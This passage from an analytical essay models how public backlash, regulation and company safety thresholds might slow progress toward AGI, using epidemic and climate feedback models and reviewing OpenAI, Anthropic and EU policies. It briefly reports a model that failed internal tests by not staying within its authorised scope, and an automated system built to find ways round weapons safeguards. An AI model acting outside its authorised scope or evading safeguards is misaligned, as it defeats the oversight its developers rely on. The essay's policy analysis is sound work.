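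Without the link to trust, a shock dies away only if β + γ is below 1, where β is how much one controversy adds to the next period and γ is the share of that effect that survives from each period to the next. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.5, one controversy leads to others that bring the total to 2.5 times the original. If γ rises to 0.7 because people remember for longer, the effect never dies away. Lai and colleagues find that a system with high trust can be unstable, but this result comes partly from their assumption that trust amplifies controversy. They did not fit the model to data or link controversy to restrictions on development.

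Job losses build up over time, but people also find new work. If each point of capability puts 2% of workers out of a job, and a displaced worker takes two years on average to find another, the share of workers out of work because of AI when AGI arrives will be 4% at g = 1, 7% at g = 2 and 13% at g = 5. These figures illustrate Leicht's comparison of weaving and farming.

Even so, faster progress makes a slowdown more likely only under some kinds of public reaction. If the hazard is proportional to the number of people out of work, the accumulated hazard is about 40% lower at g = 5 than at g = 2, because there are only 2 years in which to vote for a moratorium. If voters demand action only once job losses exceed 10%, only the fastest path triggers a slowdown. Losses on that path pass 10% after about 17 months, which leaves 7 months to pass a law before AGI.

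Unemployment may also be the wrong measure. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), on the politics of AI and work in 33 parliaments, criticises the idea that political conflict begins only after workers lose their jobs. Workers can lose power earlier, when an algorithm monitors them or their employer compares their pay with the price of software. If conflict begins at that point, a forecast that ties the reaction to rising unemployment would predict it too late.

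### Lags, duration and repeal

A law takes time to pass. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021 and legislators finished it only in 2024, while both AI and public attitudes changed considerably, as *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) points out. If a moratorium takes one year to come into force, the pressure for it has to succeed at least a year before AGI. At g = 2, this means by c = 8, and the table shows that the chance of a brake in time is 40% with the constant hazard, 28% with the exponential one and zero with the threshold. At g = 5, it means by c = 5, and the chances are 12%, 5% and zero. A lag matters most for triggers that act late, especially when progress is fast.

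A lag can also turn steady regulation into a series of overreactions. Suppose AGI is 10 points of progress away and AI would advance by 4 points a year without restrictions. The government reduces that speed by one point for each point of yearly progress it observes. If it reacts at once, progress settles at 2 points a year and AGI takes 5 years. If its information is a year old, AI gains 4 points in the first year, and the government stops progress completely in the second. In the third year it sees that progress has stopped and lifts the restrictions, and the cycle repeats. The average speed over each two-year cycle is still 2 points a year, but AGI arrives after four and a half years, halfway through a fast year. With a three-year lag, AGI arrives after two and a half years, before the government has restricted anything.

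A weaker response makes progress steadier. If the government removes only half a point of speed for each point of progress, with a one-year lag, the gains are 4, 2, 3, 2.5 and 2.75 points, and they eventually settle near 2.7.

In a common kind of gradual correction, whether a government overshoots depends on the strength of its response multiplied by the lag in its information. If it closes the gap between actual and desired speed at a rate of k per year, using information τ years old, it never overshoots when k × τ is below about 0.37. Between 0.37 and 1.57 it overshoots by less each time, and above 1.57 the swings grow. A government with k = 0.5 can therefore use information about 9 months old without overshooting, while one with k = 2 overshoots once its information is more than about 2 months old.

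Leicht's comparison with homeostasis therefore holds only if the response is fast enough. The teaching material *Negative feedback and biological oscillators* explains that, in living things too, the feedback that keeps a system steady can make it oscillate. The AI industry might swing between boom and bust even without slow legislators. In the model presented in *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), high investment or rapid spread of the technology can produce such cycles, and regulation is one factor that could turn a downswing into a long slump.

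How much a slowdown delays AGI depends on how long it lasts, how much it slows progress, and how much developers catch up afterwards. They can catch up a lot if a moratorium stops research but companies keep buying chips. Gan's equations imply that a complete halt to research for the first 12 months of the 18-month path would delay its end by only about 5 months, because companies would resume research with four times the computing power. The same halt starting at month 15 would delay it by nearly 11 months. A later slowdown is more likely to start after AGI has already arrived, but it may delay AGI more if it starts in time.

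If a law that slows AI has a constant chance of repeal each year, its average life is one year divided by that chance, or two years if the chance is 50%. The chance is unlikely to be constant, though, because the reason for the law may disappear once it works. If voters were reacting to the speed of AI progress, a successful moratorium removes their complaint, and companies will press for its repeal. Repeal is less likely if voters were reacting to what existing AI can do, because the moratorium leaves that complaint in place.

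### Which parameters data could supply

Researchers can already estimate hazards for ordinary AI laws. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) followed American states year by year until each adopted its first AI law, and estimated how a state's economy and politics changed its chance of doing so. States enacted 27 of the 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022. A state was less likely to adopt a law when its unemployment was higher, the opposite of the relationship in a job-loss trigger. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that lawmakers didn't want to look indifferent to jobs by taking up a technology that voters saw as destroying them. AI had caused little unemployment in those years, and many of the laws promoted AI, so the finding is weak evidence of how voters would respond to mass layoffs.

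Far more data is now available, but most of it is about the wrong kind of law for estimating h. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, identified 3,124 state AI bills and classified 61.7% of them as regulatory. A quarter of the bills only set up task forces, studies or reports. Even a regulatory bill, such as one against biased hiring software, need not slow the development of better models. An analyst who assumed that every AI law slows development would greatly overestimate h.

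The effect of capability is harder to estimate, because the best available AI in any given year is the same for every state. Parinandi and colleagues found that adoption became more likely over time. Better AI could explain this, but so could imitation or growing media interest. Comparing states can't separate these causes unless AI affects some states more than others, for example through layoffs or new data centres.

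The lag is probably the easiest parameter to estimate, since parliaments record when members introduce a bill and when it takes effect. Incident reports could show whether one controversy makes another more likely. Forecasters would have to estimate the duration of a moratorium on frontier models from moratoriums on other technologies.

Current data can't show what the hazard will be close to AGI. Suppose the exponential curve is exactly right up to c = 5, where the hazard is 9% a year. If the hazard keeps rising along the curve, the chance of a brake before AGI is 47%. If it levels off at 9%, the chance is 29%. Even perfect records of the first half of the path would fit both cases equally well. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models the risk of human extinction from AI in two similar ways, with a hazard that keeps rising with economic growth and with one that approaches a ceiling.

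Estimating p would require cases in which AI reached the same capability at different speeds, but there will be only one path to AGI. The closest substitute would be to compare industries or towns where AI took over a given share of the work in two years with those where it took ten. That could show whether local opposition grows more than proportionally with the speed of change, but a national government facing a foreign rival might respond differently.

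## What climate and epidemic models gained by letting policy respond

Economists ran into a version of this problem in the 1970s. Their statistical models had shown that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some governments thought they could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But once people expected prices to rise faster, workers asked for higher wages to match, and higher inflation no longer reduced unemployment. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas gave a general warning, now called the Lucas critique, that a relationship estimated under one policy can fail under another because people change their behaviour when the policy changes.

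Lucas accepted that the econometric models he criticized could forecast well over short periods, but he argued that this success was unrelated to whether they could predict the effects of a new policy. AGI forecasts that extrapolate from past growth in chip spending face the same objection, because no government capped the size of training runs during the years when that growth occurred.

Lucas wrote about how people respond to policy. Some researchers in epidemiology and climate science have modelled the other half of this feedback loop, which is how people and governments respond to events.

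### Contacts that fall as deaths rise

The standard epidemic model, SEIR, divides people into four groups: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and removed. If each infected person infects 2.5 others at the start and nobody changes their behaviour, infections keep growing until 60% of people have caught the disease, and about 89% have caught it by the end of the epidemic.

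In reality, people stay at home when they hear of deaths, and governments close schools. Rahmandad and two co-authors add this to the model with one equation:

β = β₀ × w / (1 + αf)^γ

Here β is the transmission rate, β₀ is the rate if nobody took precautions, and w is the effect of weather. The perceived death rate, f, follows the true one with a delay. The numbers α and γ set how strongly people react.

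Suppose γ = 1, the weather has no effect, and α = 0.3 when f is in daily deaths per million people. At 5 deaths per million a day, the denominator is 2.5. Each infected person then infects only one other, and the epidemic stops growing while most people are still susceptible. If 0.5% of infections are fatal, it would take 100 days at that level to infect another 10% of the population. If people reacted twice as strongly, deaths would level off at 2.5 per million a day instead. To predict deaths a few months ahead, a forecaster therefore needs to know how strongly people react to deaths, as well as about the virus itself.

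The delay leads to overreactions, as it did for the government that acted on year-old information, and deaths come in waves. The equation allows different delays for taking up and dropping precautions, because people may take them up faster than they drop them.

### Testing the feedback on COVID-19 forecasts

Most forecasters of COVID-19 left this feedback out. *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* found only one model of deaths that explicitly assumed policy would change as the pandemic got worse. The omission probably made forecasts less accurate. According to *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, models based on transmission tended to predict too many deaths, because fast growth rarely lasts once people and governments react. In an earlier version of that comparison, Imperial College's model had an error of 98.8% twelve weeks ahead, while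 the best model, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), had an error of 23.7%. The two models differed in many ways, though, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the feedback alone.

In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) tried to isolate what epidemic models gain by letting policy respond. They first collected 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths in the United States and its individual states and territories, which 61 models had produced between April 2020 and March 2021, looking up to 20 weeks ahead. They then grouped the models by design and compared their errors for the same place, date and horizon.

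For the first few weeks, models that fitted curves to past data did better than most models of transmission. Beyond four or five weeks, the transmission models did better. This fits Lucas's point that a good short-term forecast can come from a model that doesn't capture how the system works. Transmission models did best of all when their builders reset them to match the latest data before each forecast.

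IHME's model was among the most accurate over longer periods. In its main scenario, restrictions switched on or off when projected deaths in a place crossed 8 per million a day. Forecasters were using this threshold trigger function during the pandemic.

Rahmandad and colleagues then built their own model, SEIRb, from the four groups and the equation above. They left out vaccines, variants, age, travel and hospital data. They ran it for 53 states and territories on 46 dates, then ran it again with one feature removed at a time:

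- With all its features, SEIRb beat the median of all the models' forecasts, which is usually hard to beat. It ranked second among individual models at horizons beyond five weeks.
- Without the behavioural response, it did much worse than the median and worse than most individual models.
- Without resetting, it lost accuracy only over the first eight weeks or so.
- Without the weather, it lost some accuracy, mainly at longer horizons.

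SEIRb's rank is inflated because the model was built after the events it was forecasting, when it was already known that the epidemic came in waves. The comparison between versions is fairer, since all were built with the same hindsight. But the number of tests still overstates the evidence, because American states went through many of the same waves together, and a model that got one peak right would score well in dozens of places.

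A much simpler forecast, which assumed that deaths would stay at their latest level, also did well, beating many of the 61 models. Rahmandad and colleagues attribute this to the same feedback, in which caution rises when deaths rise and fades when they fall, so the epidemic keeps returning to a state where each infected person infects about one other. If feedback tends to keep an outcome steady, a forecaster can benefit from it without modelling it.

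### A climate model with voters in it

Climate scientists usually choose a high or low path for future emissions and calculate the resulting warming, much as a user of *GATE* chooses a cap on training runs. *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022) instead calculates policy and emissions together with the climate.

One climate model divides the public into people who support climate policy, oppose it or are neutral. Each year, people may change groups because of the weather they notice or the opinions of those around them. The balance of opinion then moves a carbon price up or down. Where institutions favour the status quo, a price change needs a larger majority and happens more slowly. The price cuts emissions, emissions determine warming, and warming changes the weather that people notice.

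The model has eight feedbacks. Some strengthen a change once it has begun. For example, clean technology gets cheaper as people install more of it, and a new law can persuade people that its aims are widely shared. Another can work in either direction, because a first policy may create an industry that lobbies for further policy, or provoke existing industries to block it.

Moore and colleagues had little data for many of these effects. They ran the opinion and policy parts 20,000 times from 2013 and gave more weight to the settings that best reproduced opinion and carbon prices in nine rich countries up to 2020. Sweden's carbon tax provided a second check, on how far a price reduces emissions. They then ran the whole model 100,000 times to 2100 and sorted the results into five groups:

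| Path | Share of runs | Warming by the 2090s | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48.4% | 2.3 °C | Few unusual settings |
| Aggressive action | 28.2% | 1.8 °C | Support spreads fast and technology works well |
| Technical challenges | 18.0% | 3.0 °C | Cutting emissions stays hard and expensive |
| Delayed recognition | 3.6% | 3.1 °C | Opinion and institutions change slowly |
| Little and late | 1.8% | 3.6 °C | A divided public and unresponsive institutions |

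Warming is relative to 1880–1910. With no climate policy, the model gives 3.9 °C, so even the worst group includes some policy response. On the "technical challenges" path, policy follows almost the same course as on the modal path but achieves less, so the world ends up 0.7 °C warmer.

The shares are not reliable probabilities. Moore and colleagues projected 80 years ahead from eight years of data, and they drew half of their 22 settings from ranges that those data did not narrow. The data were also more informative about public opinion than about how governments turn opinion into policy, the step that matters most here. UC Davis quoted Moore as saying that small changes in political responsiveness could sometimes tip emissions onto a very different path, so the least certain part of the model may also be one of the most important.

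Rahmandad and colleagues showed that feedback made epidemic forecasts more accurate. Nobody can check Moore and colleagues' climate forecasts for 2100 yet, but their model improves on older ones by showing which political conditions lead to which emissions.

### The policy response that was supposed to be inevitable

One climate project, the Inevitable Policy Response, did make political forecasts whose dates have since passed. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-supported network of investors, commissioned it in 2018. PRI's first full forecast, also titled *The Inevitable Policy Response*, argued that worsening weather, cheaper renewable energy and public pressure would force governments to act, and that the longer they waited, the more abrupt the action would be. It predicted that policy announcements would speed up between 2023 and 2025, when the Paris Agreement required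 countries to review their progress and submit new pledges.

In Reuters' *Markets face major risks over lax climate forecasts, top investors warn*, PRI's chief executive, Fiona Reynolds, predicted a "forceful, abrupt and disorderly" policy response by 2025. The PRI project criticised forecasts that assumed governments would do little more than they had already planned.

At first, events seemed to support the idea. In *The Inevitable Policy Response*, an update from the project, Fulton and Ling (2021) thought that Joe Biden's election and China's promise of net zero emissions by 2060 had validated it. That October, PRI's *New 2021 Forecast Policy Scenario from IPR shows rapid policy acceleration* (2021) reported that the project had raised its expectations in 48% of 124 forecasts and lowered them in 6%. The project now expected policies that would give an even chance of holding warming to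 1.8 °C.

The acceleration did not come on time. Inevitable Policy Response's *2025 Transition Forecast* (2025) found no major acceleration in climate policy during 2024, in the middle of the period when the project had expected one. Several specific forecasts also went wrong:

- Fulton and Ling expected the United States to announce a national carbon price by 2025. The 2025 forecast gave no figure for one, because too few experts answered the question and the country had no target to use instead.
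- They expected large farming countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, to have comprehensive policies on agricultural emissions by 2025. The project found that progress on low-carbon farming was insufficient in most countries in 2024.
- They expected the main tropical forest countries to end deforestation by 2030. PRI (2026) now puts the most likely date for Brazil and Indonesia at the end of the 2030s.

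The project did better on carbon charges at borders. It predicted them in 2019, and the European Union has since begun to phase them in.

The later forecasts instead report the median view of a panel of experts, about 250 in 2025 and 375 in 2026, who still expect warming of around 2 °C. IPE (2026), a publication for pension investors, noted that the experts' expectations had stabilised despite policy rollbacks, above all in the United States. But PRI now attributes much of the optimism to cheap clean technology, which the experts expect to cut emissions faster than current policy would suggest. The original temperature forecast could therefore turn out roughly right even though the political forecast it relied on was wrong.

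The project made a weak claim and a much stronger one. PRI explained that "some further policy response" was inevitable as the effects of climate change became clearer. That is nearly certain to be true, but it gives an investor almost no help in deciding when to sell coal shares. The claim that the response would be forceful and arrive by 2025 was useful, but it rested on a guess about how quickly pressure turns into law. Forecasters who predict an inevitable backlash against AI can make the same mistake of treating the force and timing of a response as being as certain as the response itself.

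### What carries over to AI

The most useful part of the COVID-19 study to copy is its test, which compares how well a forecast does with and without the political response. Rahmandad and colleagues could do this because the epidemic rose and fell several times within a year in dozens of places. There are far fewer chances to test AI forecasts this way, because only a few governments could slow the development of frontier models by much, and none has repeatedly imposed and lifted restrictions.

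The responses also differ in who has to act. A person afraid of infection can lower their risk by staying home the same day. SEIRb combines such choices with government orders, so its success doesn't show that governments alone respond quickly or predictably. One person giving up chatbots does almost nothing to slow the training of the next model. Slowing it takes a law, a refused permit or a decision by a company. In this respect AI is closer to climate change, where public concern has to act through slow institutions.

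AI also lacks the feedback that made "no change" such a good forecast of COVID-19 deaths. When people avoid each other, deaths fall, and the reason for caution goes away. A moratorium on training removes the reason for concern only for people who object to the speed of AI progress, because existing models stay as capable as before. Past carbon dioxide likewise stays in the air after emissions fall. Moore and colleagues include a similar reaction to speed, since people in their model compare today's weather only with the past eight years and so stop noticing how much the climate has warmed.

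AI capability is also harder to measure than deaths or temperatures, which have agreed units and long records. It has no agreed unit, and a test that separates this year's models may be too easy for next year's. A forecaster can still copy the practice of resetting by starting each new forecast from the laws in force and the latest polls instead of from what an older forecast predicted for today. Counts of AI incidents need more care, because they can rise either because AI is causing more harm or because more people are looking for it. Rahmandad and colleagues forecast deaths rather than infections partly because infection counts had the same weakness, as the share of infections that officials detected varied between states and over time.

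## Capability thresholds in company policies and laws

Capability has no agreed unit, but some companies and governments have committed in advance to act when an AI model passes a certain level. These commitments take the form "if a model can do X, then do Y". They are the closest real equivalent to the threshold trigger in the earlier model, and in principle a forecaster could read both the trigger and the response from the policy or law.

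OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are company rules, and the EU AI Act is a law. On 30 November 2026, the heads of both companies proposed further rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), set out principles for American legislation and described steps the company had already taken. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggested limits for the whole industry.

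| Rule | What it measures | Threshold | Required action | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | Dangerous skills, such as hacking | "Critical" level | Halt development until safeguards are good enough | OpenAI |
| Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 | Dangerous skills, such as automating AI research | Set and revised by Anthropic | No pause unless Anthropic has a significant lead | Anthropic |
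| EU AI Act | Computing power used in training | 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce risks, report incidents | European Commission |
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | Whether a new model advances the frontier | Any advance | Keep it out of capability research for 14 days | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | Gain in capability | A large gain | Keep it out of such research for 60–90 days | A public agency |
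| OpenAI's proposed limits | Text prediction and other tests | Not yet set | Show that safeguards are adequate before crossing | Left open |

### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the ability to improve AI. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model rated Critical could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also halt its development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal safety group advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions.

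OpenAI first treated a new model as having High hacking capability in February 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the next level, Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and began the release two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

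The threshold did constrain OpenAI. The company acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed it, publicly admitted that Astra had, and withheld the most dangerous abilities from most customers. But only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release, and OpenAI was also holding back some training in those weeks because of a security incident in July. The threshold itself therefore probably caused a delay of weeks rather than months.

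Under OpenAI's policy, a halt in development lasts only until OpenAI decides that the safeguards are good enough, so it could be much shorter than a forecaster who read "halt development" in 2025 might have expected. The time needed to build acceptable safeguards matters more to the forecast than the capability at which the halt begins.

OpenAI's next decision was stricter. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The model failed because of its behaviour, and an equally capable one that kept to its instructions might have passed. A trigger function based on capability alone would miss such a case. The function would need a second variable for how well developers can control their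 models, and the hazard would rise when capability grew faster than control.

Shelving a release also slows AI less than halting training does, because the company loses revenue but its researchers can still learn from the model. In The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* in September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the older company frameworks concentrated on deploying finished models. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expects to make a model much more capable. OpenAI therefore moved its check to an earlier stage as capability rose.

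### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The policy was first seriously tested in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give real help to people trying to make biological or chemical weapons. It released the model with the stronger protections that the policy required for that level of risk. Earlier that month, however, it had made the security standard for that level easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the model.

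Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, went further. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This condition limits how much the policy could delay AGI. If Anthropic were four months ahead and paused, its rivals would reach the same capability about four months later, and Anthropic could then resume. The pause would delay AGI by four months at most, and in a close race it would not delay AGI at all. So if fast progress usually comes with close competition, the rule is least likely to apply in the scenarios where AGI would come soonest. The same pattern widened the range of dates in the earlier example.

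Anthropic also revises the thresholds themselves. In June 2026, it judged in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Two months later, its *Risk Report* (2026) listed an "updated threshold" for such weapons and another for the automation of AI research. Whether these updates loosened, tightened or clarified the thresholds, anyone who had tied a forecast to the June definitions had to redo it.

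Anthropic has kept some of its promises early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal to build, by 1 January 2027, an automated system that finds ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme. Anthropic finished on 6 October 2026. This is evidence of competence, but the goal never required Anthropic to slow down, so it is weak evidence about whether the company would keep a promise that required slowing down.

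Anthropic's conduct in the months around the new policy is better evidence of restraint. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches article about Anthropic, the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Anthropic accepted one of its longest known delays just as it was dropping its formal pledge to pause, so a company can show more restraint than its written thresholds require, as well as less.

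### The EU's compute threshold

The EU AI Act sets a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training, which avoids the problem of measuring dangerous skills. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

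A developer can estimate this number before training starts and has little room to reinterpret it. But the number is a poor guide to capability because algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, a result that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take fewer than 4 × 10²³ in 2026. A model could then match the capability that once counted as a systemic risk while staying far below the threshold. The Commission can lower the number to account for these gains, but it could also raise it.

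The threshold's duties have applied to companies since August 2025. They do little to slow development because they only require testing, risk reduction, security and reporting. The Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but the company could keep developing it for sale elsewhere. A developer close to AGI will also have passed 10²⁵ operations long before, so the threshold adds nothing to the hazard late in the path to AGI, when most triggers based on capability would take effect.

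### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei wants to slow AI development rather than stop it. In his essay, he calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. For its next model, Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

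Amodei calls six weeks substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. But the delay is small compared with the pace of AI progress. WPXI also reports that the research group METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic lost six full weeks of progress in a year, it would still advance almost 1.8 times as far as it would have in a whole year at the old speed. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) notes that small-scale research continues, so the actual loss is probably smaller.

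The more original idea is a compulsory wait. Amodei fears "recursive self-improvement", in which AI designs its own successors without human involvement and each one does so faster than the last. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models, though safety research is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

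A fixed wait slows fast progress much more than slow progress. Suppose each model does all the research for the next one, and nobody does any while waiting:

| Research time per model | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 314 days (5% longer) | 390 days (30% longer) |
| 30 days | 44 days (47% longer) | 120 days (4 times as long) |

A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations of models a year, however good AI became at research. It would slow progress less than this limit suggests, since people and older models could keep working during the wait. Unlike most political responses, the wait would have a stronger effect as AI sped up, without a legislature having to notice the acceleration and pass a new law in time.

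Amodei's other principles would take the final decision on training and deploying a model away from the companies. According to Mynavi News, developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. The authorities could block a model's training or deployment if it reached a set level of capability without matching safety and security. None of this is law. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted parts of it, but a company cannot give a regulator the power to overrule its decisions.

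### OpenAI's evolving limits

OpenAI's proposal would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, even if it behaves as its developers intend, because people might lose control of a system they could no longer understand. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the test to focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

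The main measure of capability would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity changes smoothly, and it doesn't stop being useful the way an exam does once models get nearly every question right.

It has serious drawbacks as a legal trigger. InfoCom, drawing on a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without getting closer to its limit. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot check them.

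These limits cannot yet serve as a trigger function, because OpenAI has not said what they would be or who would enforce them. Since the limits are meant to rise as safeguards improve, their effect on AGI depends on how fast that happens. Developers may never have to wait if safeguards improve quickly, but slow improvement could hold AI at one level for years, a far stronger restraint than anything in Amodei's essay.

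### Objections from the industry

Some critics doubt that Anthropic has given up anything. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work. The company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October, weeks before Amodei presented the delay as part of a plan to slow down. The complaint about his presentation is fair, but the prospectus also makes the delay more credible because, as the article concedes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

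Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but this is weak evidence that investors saw little cost in the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

Others object to the proposed law. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost from the combative financial site ZeroHedge, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil. He argues that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI, and that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect them from competition. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, had replied to Amodei's earlier essay in September that each company should police itself without forming a cartel. Le Pogam is right that it matters who does the judging, but a wait that applies only to companies at the frontier would not burden a small newcomer until it caught up.

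Rivals are a bigger problem for the forecast. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and an American law would leave Chinese companies free to continue. Anthropic released its most powerful models yet on 9 November, two months after Amodei first called for a slower pace. AGI arrives when the fastest developer builds it, so a pause at one company delays AGI only if that company would have built it first, and then by no more than its lead over the next developer.

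The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports regulation but doubts that these rules would constrain companies in practice. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. Companies could likewise meet a new federal duty by writing reports that satisfy the law without changing what they do. He also thinks that evaluators have not received the full access they were promised, because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

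### Thresholds that move

A company gives up nothing when it promises to stop at a distant level of capability. It has the strongest reason to change the rule when it reaches that threshold, because by then it has a valuable model, investors who expect revenue and competitors close behind.

In the earlier model, AGI arrives at c = 10. Suppose a company's policy would halt development at c = 8, but each time AI gets close to the threshold, there is a 60% chance that the company raises it by one point. The company must raise the threshold twice to reach AGI without a halt, which has a 60% × 60% = 36% chance of happening. The chance of a halt is therefore 64%, although the written policy implies 100%.

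This figure depends heavily on competition. If close rivals raise the chance of each revision to 90%, the chance of a halt falls to 19%. If a comfortable lead lowers the chance of each revision to 30%, the chance of a halt rises to 91%. These numbers are illustrative, but Anthropic's policy now makes this dependence on competition explicit.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both so far restricted or delayed products at real cost, sometimes before they were sure that a model was dangerous. The delays with known dates lasted between a few weeks and about four months, and the companies decided when to end them. For a forecast of AGI, these policies justify a high probability of short slowdowns as models become more dangerous, but they give much less reason to expect a long one unless an outside authority gains the power to impose it.

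## Incidents as triggers for regulation

Many people who expect governments to impose a long slowdown think that an accident will be what moves them.

An accident becomes policy in five steps. First, it does harm or comes close enough to frighten people. Second, people blame AI rather than a careless employee or an ordinary software fault. Third, the public and politicians pay attention. Fourth, somebody has a proposal ready. Fifth, people with the power to adopt the proposal do so before attention moves on. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a 33% chance.

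The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the middle of this sequence in *After Disaster* (1997), which compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls an event a "focusing event" if it is sudden and rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. Officials therefore cannot deal with the problem quietly. Groups that had been losing the argument can use the event to win support, so focusing events matter more where such groups already exist.

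John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why the proposal usually comes before the accident. In his account, problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately. Advocates may spend years refining a solution while they wait for a problem to attach it to. A "policy window" can open after a disaster or an election, when officials notice the problem and the politics are favourable. It closes when attention shifts or a first attempt fails.

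The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 fits both accounts. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, then passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill. People had not forgotten the spill, as Hobbhahn's comparison with AI incidents would suggest. But the law made companies pay more for spills and phased in double-hulled tankers, without trying to reduce how much oil they produced.

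### Klee and Three Mile Island

Klee expects a much more drastic result for AI. His 2022 essay relies on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Nobody died, and cancer rates nearby showed no clear rise. But *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown, had opened 12 days earlier, and by September 200,000 people were protesting against nuclear power in New York. According to Klee, the United States then authorised no new reactors until 2012, although electricity sales roughly doubled in that time.

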